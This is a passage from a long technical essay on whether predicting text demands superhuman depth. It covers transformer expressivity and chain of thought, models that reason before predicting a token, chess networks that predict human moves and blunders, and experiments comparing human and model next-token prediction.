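Poets and mathematicians usually publish only what is left after hours of drafting, whereas a doctor who thinks aloud puts most of her reasoning on the page. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle, in which performers insult each other in rhyme. A person can spend an hour writing the verses, but training rewards a model for predicting every word on the fly. He estimated that GPT-4 has about 200 sequential steps to do this, or however many layers it has.

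Suppose a rapper needs a second line and thinks of 64 that rhyme with the first. Over an hour she rejects 60 of them because the rhythm is off or the joke isn't funny, then picks one of the remaining four on a whim. A predictor that can't judge the lines gives all 64 the same odds and loses 6 bits. One that judges them as well as she does loses only the 2 bits that depend on her whim.

A stronger version of the example is a theorem followed by a proof that took years to find. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor needed another year to repair a gap. A model reading the published proof uses no more layers for each token than it would for simpler text.

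The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people can also rap on the spot. But an improviser can use any line that works, whereas the predictor has to give good odds to the line someone else chose after an hour of revision. His remark still points to a weakness in the example. If the rapper can judge the 64 lines in an hour, a model that judges them in a fraction of a second is faster but hasn't done anything she can't do. The test for depth gives the human specialist ample time, so a model can't pass it on speed alone.

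### What fits into one pass

A transformer computes the odds for the next token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer performs two operations at every position in the text. The first, called attention, gathers information from earlier positions, and the second processes the result. During the pass, a layer's output goes only to later layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so it could perform at most 192 of these operations in sequence per pass. A longer text adds positions, which are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add steps to the sequence.

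*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute. It compares them with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A few layers of gates can compute what one transformer layer computes, so a transformer that calculates with realistic precision can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one pass.

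*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests transformers on three kinds of problem that computer scientists believe must be solved step by step. One is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, as in a game of shuffled cups. Another is squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Dividing by 1,000, for example, leaves the last three digits, so the sequence from 3 runs 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 841. The third is working out the output of a circuit gate by gate. Without written steps, the transformers either needed many layers or failed.

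This limit is looser than "200 steps" may suggest, because some long calculations have shortcuts. Given 1,000 shuffles, a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which leaves 500, then combine those, and reach a single rearrangement after ten rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that letting the number of layers grow this slowly probably takes transformers beyond TC⁰, while making the layers wider does not. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for repeated squaring with large, well-chosen numbers.

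Written steps help because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. According to Li and colleagues, a model that writes T steps before its answer can do about T operations in sequence, even if it has few layers. In their tests, written steps let transformers with few layers solve all three kinds of problem. The table gives the results Kolaitis and Sengupta collect for an input of n tokens.

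| Steps written before the answer | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Only problems that take a computer at most about n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that take a computer polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The results for n steps and for a fixed power of n assume a simplified form of attention. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, so in theory the written steps might add nothing, though few experts believe that. Written steps also can't make every problem practical, since finding a long random string from its hash would still take far more steps than anyone could run. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that a transformer may be able to carry out a method without being able to learn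 it.

### A multiplication with and without the working

Suppose a web page says "4827 × 6359 = 30694893". The writer may have used a calculator or a sheet of scrap paper, but a model has to predict the answer straight after the equals sign. To find a digit of the answer, number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Then

sₖ = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

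digit k = last digit of (sₖ + carry from the columns to the right)

For the thousands digit, k is 3, so s₃ = 7×6 + 2×3 + 8×5 + 4×9 = 124. The columns to the right carry over 10, which makes 134, so the digit is 4. The digit depends on ten small multiplications, including those behind the carry.

With the working shown, the page might say

4827 × 6359 = 43443 + 241350 + 1448100 + 28962000 = 30694893

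To get each of the four numbers in the middle, the model only has to multiply 4827 by a single digit and append zeros. It then adds the four numbers, which are already on the page.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units digit first. When the training text contained only problems and answers, the network got less than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. They then trained the two-layer network on text that included the working, and removed a little more of it in each round until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got every product right without writing any working.

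So two layers are enough for this task, and the first network failed because of how it learned. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on many products at once. The successful network computed products of digit pairs in its first layer, stored them at different positions in the text, and collected the ones it needed in its second layer. Bai and colleagues found that a network could learn the task without seeing the working if they also trained it to predict the running total for each digit.

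In theory, too, one pass can be enough, since multiplication is in TC⁰, but this depends on the kind of attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers a weaker kind, which picks out a single position at a time instead of averaging over many. With this kind, the number of written steps needed to find a digit of a product grows at least in proportion to the length of the factors.

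Correct multiplication lowered the loss equally whether or not the training text showed intermediate results, but the model learned the method only when the text included those results for it to learn first. A model may therefore fail to learn a skill from web pages that give only answers, even though the skill would lower its loss on them.

### What the finished page leaves out

A published proof includes the steps that lead to the result, but not the failed attempts or the reasons for abandoning them. Suppose a mathematician spends two years trying 32 approaches that look equally promising, and only the last works. The paper begins with that approach. A predictor that can't tell which approach will work loses 5 bits when the paper names it, while one that could test all 32 in a single pass would lose almost nothing.

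Once the paper has named the approach, both predictors can use it. An expert reader can then predict much of what follows, because each step narrows down the next. Predicting a proof line by line is therefore much easier than finding it from the theorem alone. If a good predictor loses 2 bits per token on a 20,000-token paper, its total loss is 40,000 bits. The choice of approach, which took two years to find, accounts for 5 of those bits. A real proof may contain a few dozen such choices, but most of the loss still comes from wording and notation.

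Proofs also omit routine steps. "It follows easily that" may replace a page of algebra, which a predictor has to do in its layers before it can predict the next formula well. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses the steps "not stated between the lines of a proof" as an example of the reasoning implicit in almost all writing.

A model may fail to learn a method from text that omits too many steps, as happened with multiplication. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes networks trained to tell whether a 50-bit string contained an odd number of ones. When few of the training examples wrote out the steps at length, networks trained only on next-token prediction failed on new strings. They did much better after reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer.

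Some developers now try to put the missing reasoning back. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage of training at Meta in which an existing model inserts passages of reasoning into ordinary text. A new model is trained on the expanded text, and then reinforcement learning trains it to produce more useful reasoning of its own. The inserted passages are reconstructions that may explain why the published approach works, but they can't recover the 31 attempts that the mathematician threw away.

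### Reasoning before the next token

Another method lets a model write notes before it predicts. Quiet-STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early version. After every token, the model writes a short hidden "thought" and makes one prediction with it and one without. A small added network sets the weight of each prediction. Training makes a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the actual next words more than the average thought did.

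Zelikman and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B, an open model, using ordinary web text. The thoughts mainly improved predictions of difficult tokens, which makes sense because predicting the end of a common phrase doesn't require reasoning. Without training on either test, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense.

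In principle, the thoughts don't help a perfect model of the text. They contain no new facts, so they can't lower the minimum loss for a predictor with unlimited computation. But they give a limited predictor more computation for a hard token, which may bring its loss closer to that minimum.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, went further and let a model reason at length about a single token. They took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and trained it on competition maths problems with their solutions. At each chosen position, the model made eight attempts to reason its way to the next token, earning a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. The table shows how often the model predicted correctly on new text from the same collection. The "easy" tokens are only relatively easy, because the test left out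 all the tokens that the original model was fairly sure about.

| How the model predicted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering at once | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After the new training, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Reasoning didn't help at first, perhaps because the original model had learned to solve problems rather than guess how a text continues. After training, reasoning raised accuracy by three to four percentage points, enough to match a model more than twice the size that answered immediately. Some of the gain may come from practice on this kind of text, because the comparison doesn't include a model that had the same practice without reasoning. The results also measure accuracy rather than log loss, and a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't encourage a model to give accurate probabilities.

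The reasoning wasn't necessarily about mathematics either. In a sample that Dong and colleagues print, the model's reasoning is about what usually follows "we can go over some" in a textbook, and it compares "examples", "steps" and "methods". This is a sensible way to lower the loss, since so much of the loss comes from wording, but it is very different from finding a proof.

The successor that Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLP* uses a reward much closer to log loss:

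reward = log₂ p(next token | text, thought) − log₂ p(next token | text)

A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40% gets a reward of 2 bits, which is exactly how much it reduces the loss. The 10% comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that doesn't write thoughts. This training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. The tests measure how well the model answers questions, so they don't show how much better it became at predicting new text.

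Writing out a thought for every token is slow, so other researchers have tried to avoid it. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes training a model in stages until it predicts the next token directly again, much as the multiplication network learned to do without its working. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues feed a model's internal state back into it several times before it outputs a token. In each extra round, the model has to predict one token further ahead, which encourages it to plan. The method did substantially better than ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and a test of logical reasoning, all tasks where an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

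### Known proofs and proofs out of reach

By late 2026, language models had written proofs of results that no mathematician had proved, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of these proofs. They don't establish what a model can learn from text prediction alone because, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues note, the leading reasoning models also depend on later training, including rewards for answers that a program can check. These models can also write at great length before settling on a proof, so they aren't limited to the single pass in Yudkowsky's example.

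Predicting a famous proof is weak evidence of a model's speed or depth, because the model has probably read the proof many times in textbooks and lecture notes. When the proof is new to the model but within reach of specialists, predicting its key steps in one pass requires speed. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. He found most of it alone from the mathematics available to him, so a model that predicted his main ideas from the same mathematics would have done seven years of a specialist's work in moments. That would be astonishing, even though the ideas were within a person's reach.

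Predicting a proof demands depth if no specialist could have found it from the same context. Few human proofs qualify, since the author usually worked from published mathematics that other specialists could also read. But the difficulty also depends heavily on what the predictor has read. Fermat wrote down his theorem around 1637, and Wiles's proof relies on branches of mathematics that did not exist then. A model that had read nothing later than 1637 would have to invent much of the next three centuries' mathematics to predict the proof's main steps, and no mathematician of Fermat's time could have done that in a lifetime.

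Predicting new proofs by machines could also require depth. If an AI system finds a proof that no specialist could have found, and someone puts it online, the next model to train on that page has to predict it. Predicting the page would then require more than unaided people can do, as with a chess game that includes an engine's scores.

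## Made-up words and human mistakes

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* includes two examples of text that takes no effort to write, a made-up nonsense word and a human mistake. Yudkowsky argued that predicting either can take more intelligence than producing it.

### A word that nobody has used before

Suppose you ask someone to make up random words, and he says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagined a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and assigns a 20% chance that the next word is "mongo". Such a mind could also play the speaker convincingly, but that wouldn't mean it was only as smart as he is. Yudkowsky added that GPT models were not at this level.

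A reader who knows nothing about the speaker and gives equal odds to 50,000 possible words has a loss of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits on "mongo". The mind that gives it a 20% chance has a loss of log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, which is 13.3 bits lower.

Its average saving is much smaller, because if its odds are accurate, a word that it gives 20% turns up only one time in five. If it spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining words, it loses 15.9 bits whenever that word doesn't turn up and 13.2 bits on average, only 2.4 bits less than the ignorant reader loses. To save more, it would have to narrow down the other words too.

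Any saving in bits depends on whether the choice left traces in something the speaker wrote. People seldom invent words from nothing. "Morvelkainen" ends like a Finnish surname, and "mongo" is the first half of MongoDB, the name of a database. If the speaker had often complained online about his database, a reader could reasonably give "mongo" better odds than one in 50,000. General habits help too. When people pick a random number from 1 to 10, they choose 7 far more than a tenth of the time. But if the speaker had picked each letter by rolling dice, nothing he ever wrote would help, and a reader's skill would not reduce the number of bits lost.

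Kulveit objected that a mind able to give "mongo" a 20% probability belongs in "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". He thought this would take so much data and such abundant computing power that even a superintelligence couldn't do it, and that imagining it confuses people's intuitions about real models. A mind with limited resources would put little effort into predicting a list of random words, because the same effort would improve its predictions more elsewhere.

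He is right that the 20% is too remote to reason from, but the example doesn't need it. A reader who gets the odds up to one in 5,000 saves 3.3 bits when the word is "mongo", and that takes no godlike ability. It mainly takes information. An ordinary reader could guess "mongo" if the speaker had used it in a post an hour earlier.

### Playing someone's mistakes

In Yudkowsky's other example, an actress knows you so well that she can predict which mistakes you will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays you on stage, but this doesn't mean she is as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a model has to predict the particular errors people make, which is harder than making some errors of its own.

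Kulveit answered that people make two kinds of error. Some are random, and predicting exactly which ones a person will make is like predicting lottery numbers. Others are systematic, and the simplest way to predict those is often to copy the process that produces them.

A pupil who writes 52 − 37 = 25, when the right answer is 15, may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. Anyone who applies the same faulty rule to his next problem, 63 − 24, will predict his answer of 41, and needs no more skill than he has to do so.

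But another faulty rule also gives 25 for the first sum. The pupil may borrow a ten correctly and then forget to take it off the tens column, in which case his next answer will be 49. After one sum, a predictor that gives both rules equal probability has a loss of one bit on the next answer. That answer then shows which rule to copy. The pupil never has to work out which rule he is using, and he doesn't know that it is wrong.

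A predictor can therefore copy a process easily only after identifying it. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the nonsense word "mongo", arguing that finding out exactly who is talking seems like harder mental work than saying the word. He also doubted that a predictor has to work like the thing it predicts, since a person can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without functioning much like a piece of flint.

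### Human moves at each rating

Chess is the best place to measure this, because its records contain billions of human decisions and an engine can identify the bad ones. In 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* described nine Maia networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each network was most accurate on players rated close to its own band. Accuracy peaked at 50.8% for the 1100 network and 52.9% for the 1900 network.

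The same study gave the task to strong engines. Versions of Stockfish with a limited search chose the human move 33 to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela reached 46%. Weakening Stockfish adds mistakes, but they aren't the ones people make, so the stronger versions predicted moves better than the weaker versions did for players of almost every strength, even fairly weak ones.

*Maia-2* reports a later comparison on one set of positions. The table gives the share of human moves that the best version of each program predicted.

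| Program | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia (2020) | 51.5% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Maia-2's lead over Leela shrinks from 11 points among the weaker players to 5 among the strongest, who find the engine's move more often.

On another set of positions, Maia-2 had an average perplexity of 4.07, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.0 bits per move. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) puts the average number of legal moves at over 30, so assigning equal odds to every legal move would give a loss of around 5 bits. Nobody knows how much a better predictor could reduce the 2-bit loss. Accuracy can't get close to 100%, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

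Tarun Kumar S (2026) gives a finer breakdown in *Otter*, based on 100,000 positions in each rating band. One version of his network received only the board and the players' ratings. The second also received the last 20 moves, and the third added the clock.

| Rating | Board and ratings | With last 20 moves | With clock too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1100 | 42.3% | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| 1100–1199 | 45.6% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
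| 1200–1299 | 47.0% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| 1300–1399 | 47.7% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| 1400–1499 | 47.9% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| 1500–1599 | 47.6% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| 1600–1699 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| 1700–1799 | 48.7% | 53.9% | 56.5% |
| 1800–1899 | 49.2% | 54.5% | 56.9% |
| 1900–1999 | 49.7% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| 2000 and above | 49.4% | 54.6% | 56.8% |

The weakest players are the hardest to predict. Tarun Kumar S takes the gain from earlier moves as evidence that players carry habits and momentum through a game, but some of it probably has another cause. The third version's advantage over the first was largest, at 12.6 points, in the first five moves by each side, when the board already shows nearly everything a list of moves could add. The list may just help a small network recognize a familiar opening. The 2020 study excluded those early moves from its test and found that recent history added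 about 3 points, which is a better guide to what a game reveals about its players.

Progress since 2020 has been steady but modest. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia networks at 51.6% on the same positions where Maia-3 scored 57.1%.

### Which blunders a program can foresee

These studies count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Every program predicted good moves better than bad ones, but Maia almost always did better than Leela, even on blunders. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. A random choice among 30 moves would be right about 3% of the time.

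Both teams sorted blunders by severity rather than by the player's rating, so there is no table like the one above for mistakes. But some errors are clearly typical of a certain level of play. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, the networks predict that players fall for a tempting pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicts an inferior move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating.

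Other systematic errors have known causes. Chess players tend to overlook retreats and moves at the edge of the board, and to favor captures and checks. *Modeling the Centaur* looked for these biases in Maia, which was trained only on human games. Compared with Leela, Maia favored captures and checks and made fewer moves at the edge, but it did not avoid retreats.

The 2020 study also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, without predicting the move itself. On a test where half of the moves were blunders, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had information such as the ratings, the clock and an engine's score. Another network was right 76.9% of the time when predicting whether more than a tenth of the players who had reached a common position blundered there. The tests used different positions, so the figures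 aren't strictly comparable. Still, the higher accuracy on the second test fits Kulveit's distinction, since one player's lapse is partly luck, whereas a position where many players blunder has a trap in it.

Tarun Kumar S reports that his network systematically underpredicts blunders, and he attributes this to their rarity, which gives them little weight in training. However, his evidence is about which move the network ranks first. Suppose one player in ten leaves the queen to be captured in some position and the rest play the same sensible move. The predictor with the lowest loss gives the blunder a probability of 10%, so it never ranks the blunder first. Counting only first choices would therefore suggest that it underpredicts the blunder, even though its probability is correct.

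### What a player's other games reveal

The mind in Yudkowsky's thought experiment had read the speaker's entire social media history. The chess equivalent is a network trained on one player's games. *Matilda* (2026), which models the styles of strong players, cites work from 2022 in which training Maia further on an individual's games raised its accuracy on that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points. The improvement required at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 games the original network was often better.

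Other attempts gained less. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.5% from training Maia-2 further on individual players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found a gain of half a point when few games were available. It did better with a method that first learns the styles of prototype players who had left many games, then describes a new player in terms of them. According to *Matilda*, this method works with only about 20 games.

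A program can nevertheless recognize a player with high accuracy from a few games, because the small amounts of information in each move add up. Suppose that knowing who is playing saves a quarter of a bit in predicting each move. Then each move also reveals a quarter of a bit about who is playing, because the move and the player's identity carry the same amount of information about each other. If the clues are independent, 40 moves reveal 10 bits, enough to pick one player out of about 1,000.

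### A strong player acting weak

When a network predicts a weak player's blunder, it may be copying a weak player's thinking, as Kulveit suggested, or it may resemble the actress, who knows better. Jiao and colleagues' experiments on Maia-2 support the second explanation, since retraining only the last layer recovered most of the good moves at low ratings. The recovery hardly depended on training at those ratings. When they trained the layer only on the network's internal states at its highest rating setting, the network still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest rating band, up from 14.4% before retraining. Without any retraining, amplifying the internal features linked to the relevant chess concept, such as a threat to a piece, raised the figure to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

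There is some evidence for copying too. *Maia-2* reports that simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, are equally easy to read from the network at every rating, but an overall evaluation of the position is harder to read at low ratings. The concepts that Jiao and colleagues tested were also facts about the current board. So the network may keep track of threats at every rating but, at low ratings, judge the position more as a weak player would. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism they found is the only one, or that language models work the same way.

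In either case, a person can make mistakes without having a model of themselves, while predicting those mistakes requires one. But teachers and chess coaches routinely build such models of their pupils. The chess studies compared programs with one another, not with coaches, so they don't show that predicting errors takes more skill than a human specialist has.

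## Which examples test depth and which test breadth, averaging or memory

Most of the nine examples, like the prediction of human mistakes, fail to test depth, though for different reasons. The table compares them, and its fourth column lists what could produce a low loss without depth.

| Example | What it demands | Does the context settle the answer? | What can replace depth | Learnable in steps? | Verdict |
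|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash then plaintext, product then primes | Reversing a one-way function | Yes | Memory of a published pair, guessing a common password | Hardly at all | Depth |
| Detective story | Reasoning from clues to culprit | Yes, if the story is fair | Memory of the plot, genre habits | Yes | Ordinary human reasoning |
| Paper's results | Foreseeing an experiment | Partly, because of chance | Wide reading, pooling many studies | Often | Breadth so far, but depth in cases such as protein shapes |
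| News story | Forecasting events | Partly, since much never reaches print | Memory of later articles, calibration, pooling | Yes | Breadth and averaging so far |
| Chess game with result and ratings | Giving odds for people's moves | Partly | Averaging out players' errors | Yes | No depth; averaging explains the strong play |
| Chess game with engine scores | Judging positions as an engine does | Nearly | Running the engine | Yes, until the last stretch | Depth, against people without computers |
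| Expert's transcript | Knowing what the expert knows | Partly, since the scan is off the page | Wide knowledge, memory of published cases | Yes | Breadth, with possible depth where an outcome follows |
| Proof or poem | Finding in one pass what took hours | Partly | Memory of famous works | Only if the text shows enough of the working | Speed, and rarely depth |
| Made-up words and mistakes | Reading a person's habits | Slightly for words, partly for mistakes | Knowing the person, copying a faulty rule | Only for systematic habits | No depth shown |

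### Where depth comes from

Only the hash and the prime factors always test depth. The engine's scores test it if the opposing specialist has no computer. Papers and transcripts can test it when they report a measurement, such as a protein's shape or a biopsy result, that follows from the context in a way no specialist has worked out. In all these cases, something other than a human writer determined the answer.

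The hash fits this pattern even though the programmer chose her own letters, because SHA-256 fixed how those letters relate to the hash on the page, and a predictor has to work out that relation. In a detective story, the author builds the relation between clues and culprit so that readers can follow it. A doctor gets from symptoms to a diagnosis by reasoning that her colleagues share. People can follow such links because people made them for one another. By contrast, cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could work backwards from a hash to its input, and the way a protein folds doesn't depend on anyone understanding it.

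An example demands depth only if the context determines the answer and people can't work out the connection. A cause outside the text isn't enough. Physics determined the path of Mars, but Kepler worked it out. A vote in parliament may depend on a private promise, in which case nobody can predict it from the newspapers, however long they think.

Predicting text that people make up themselves could still require some depth. Writers leave faint traces of who they are, such as how often they use "of" or where they put commas, and a network might combine thousands of these in a way that no expert on style could. But this would probably improve the prediction of any one word only slightly, and an expert with a computer can also count features like commas.

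Whether a model can learn to meet a demand depends on whether partial understanding lowers the loss. With a hash it hardly does, so the purest example of depth is a poor guide to what training could produce. Engine scores and protein shapes are much better guides, because the answers are beyond unaided people but a network can approach them by degrees. For example, a network that gets a protein's overall fold roughly right also gets many of the distances between its atoms roughly right. But even for these tasks, researchers trained special networks on large collections of examples in a uniform format, which is very different from training a model on text where a few such examples appear among recipes and forum posts.

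### Better predictors that write worse

Beating people at prediction doesn't establish depth. The clearest evidence for this comes from ordinary web pages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported two experiments in 2022 on how well people predict the next token. The revised version, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, appeared in 2024.

In the first experiment, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time, guessing each token before the website revealed it. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood, and the rest came from a Facebook group and earned $30 an hour. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant.

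Practice hardly helped. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens mattered more, because most people don't know how a model's vocabulary splits a surname or a web address. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between players and models narrowed considerably. Excluding the other tokens may have removed a handicap for the players, or the rare names on which models do unusually well.

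Memory of the test pages seems to explain little of the gap. On another collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M predicted the right token 48.1% of the time in passages from its training data and 48.3% in passages that its developers had kept out of that data.

The second experiment compared log loss. Nobody can write down odds for 50,000 tokens, so Redwood estimated people's odds from comparisons. A player saw the start of a web page and two possible next tokens, the true one and one that GPT-2 small had produced. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the true one. The method relies on this identity, where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary:

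p(true token) = 1 / Σ [p(x) / p(true token)]

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a player thought one wrong token was half as likely as the true one and the other a tenth as likely. The player's probability for the true token would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 62.5%. For the full vocabulary, the researchers asked about a sample of tokens and weighted the answers to correct for how often GPT-2 small produces each one.

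The researchers also had to stop the set-up from distorting the answers. A player who believes that GPT-2 small writes exactly like people should answer 50% every time, because either token is then equally likely to be the true one. The researchers therefore used a weighted scoring rule under which players did best by reporting their own odds, but some players found the rule hard to understand. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same odds for the same page, which can't be quite right.

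In the 1,640 comparisons, people scored worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Poor calibration and the limited choice of probabilities may each explain part of the gap. One of the researchers later wrote that the 2022 version had slightly overstated the results, but was still confident that people do much worse than the smallest models used in practice to write text.

GPT-2 beat people at prediction even though its own writing was less coherent than theirs. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor needs accurate odds for all of them. Those odds depend on details such as the frequency of surnames and the standard wording around a newspaper photograph, which have little to do with coherence. A model can therefore have a much lower average loss than people and still be much worse at following an argument.

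### Whether the game was fair to people

Several readers objected that the players had been beginners. People call DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo superhuman in comparison with professionals who trained for years, but there are no professional token predictors. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* says that some people might beat a model like GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat a much larger one.

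Another critic argued that the game doesn't measure human prediction at all. On this view, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and language skill grows out of those predictions, but a person choosing an answer on a website can't access them. GPT-3 would score nothing either if it had to look at the screen and move a mouse. The critic proposed judging people's prediction by the abilities it supports, such as reading, writing and mathematics, where people were still ahead at the time.

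Others replied that people may be good at mathematics for reasons other than a superb ability to predict internet text. Predicting which of two synonyms a stranger will choose lowers a model's loss but makes no difference to most people's lives, so people have little reason to learn it. This seems the stronger position. If people do have a hidden talent for prediction, the models' lead over them is smaller than it looks and is even weaker evidence of depth.

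The log loss on an article is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model with a lower total loss on the tokens also has a lower loss on the article. A further suggestion was to test whole articles because a model could predict each word well and still write an article that no person would, but writing an article that passes for human is a different task from predicting one.

Earlier measurements disagreed about whether people or models predict text better. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. Redwood's researchers rejected the human figure because it came from a study that had asked people how human various sentences seemed, fitted a curve to the scores of some weak models, and extended the curve far beyond those scores.

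A better precedent is a gambling game that Thomas Cover and Roger King devised in the 1970s. A player bets a share of their capital on each possible next character, and more accurate odds leave them with more capital at the end. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives the estimate from this game as 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, the average in Redwood's texts, that is 5.6 to 6.1 bits per token. GPT-Neo-125M's perplexity on held-out text corresponds to about 4.9 bits per token, and that of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to about 3.6. These figures come from different texts, so the size of the gap means little. But the gamblers had a more natural way to state their odds than Redwood's players did, and they still appear to have predicted less accurately than a small model.

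### What the models' lead consists of

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute language models' lead over human readers at predicting text to more training data and better memory. A model is likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", while many readers don't know the answer. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, which is 150,000 times as many. A model can also sometimes memorize a passage after training on it only a few times.

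Models also keep all of the earlier text available, which helps with a Russian novel that has a cast of dozens. When a passage occurs twice, they can give the repeated words a probability near 1, while people predict them much less accurately. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that language models playing Shannon's guessing game predicted a growing share of characters with certainty as the context got longer. Shannon had thought that the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters.

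Some of the evidence comes from timing people as they read, since people read a word faster if they expect it. In earlier studies, language models that predicted text better also estimated reading times better. Since about 2022, the most accurate models have estimated reading times worse than less accurate ones, partly because they predict names like "Tupelo" much better than readers do. Similarly, training a model on some biology or physics text makes it a better match for readers who know the field, but too much of that training makes the match worse. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as observational and preliminary, because most of the studies used natural texts and didn't control what readers knew or had to remember.

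If they are right, language models' lead over people in predicting ordinary text requires very little depth. Redwood's players had only the page in front of them, whereas a specialist with a library could look up where Elvis was born, and a reader with the novel open could turn back to check a name.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because its task is roughly to model everything that humanity writes, which suits no single human mind. He compared this with recommending products to a hundred million customers. Amazon's software would do that better than any person, but a person who studied one customer would probably beat the software on that customer. He suggested that humanity as a whole would predict text significantly better than one person if everyone studied one other person and read everything that person had written. He also thought that GPT-4 needed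 more data than people do to learn a pattern, which would put it behind them in the kind of learning that depth seems to require.

### Experiments on denoising, selection and generalization

A model that outperforms everyone who wrote its training data may be averaging their answers, choosing among them or combining them. Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world to study each possibility separately. It has about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and 54,500 facts such as where someone died. A language model generated the names, so no other model could have learned the facts already. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs for a model to learn from.

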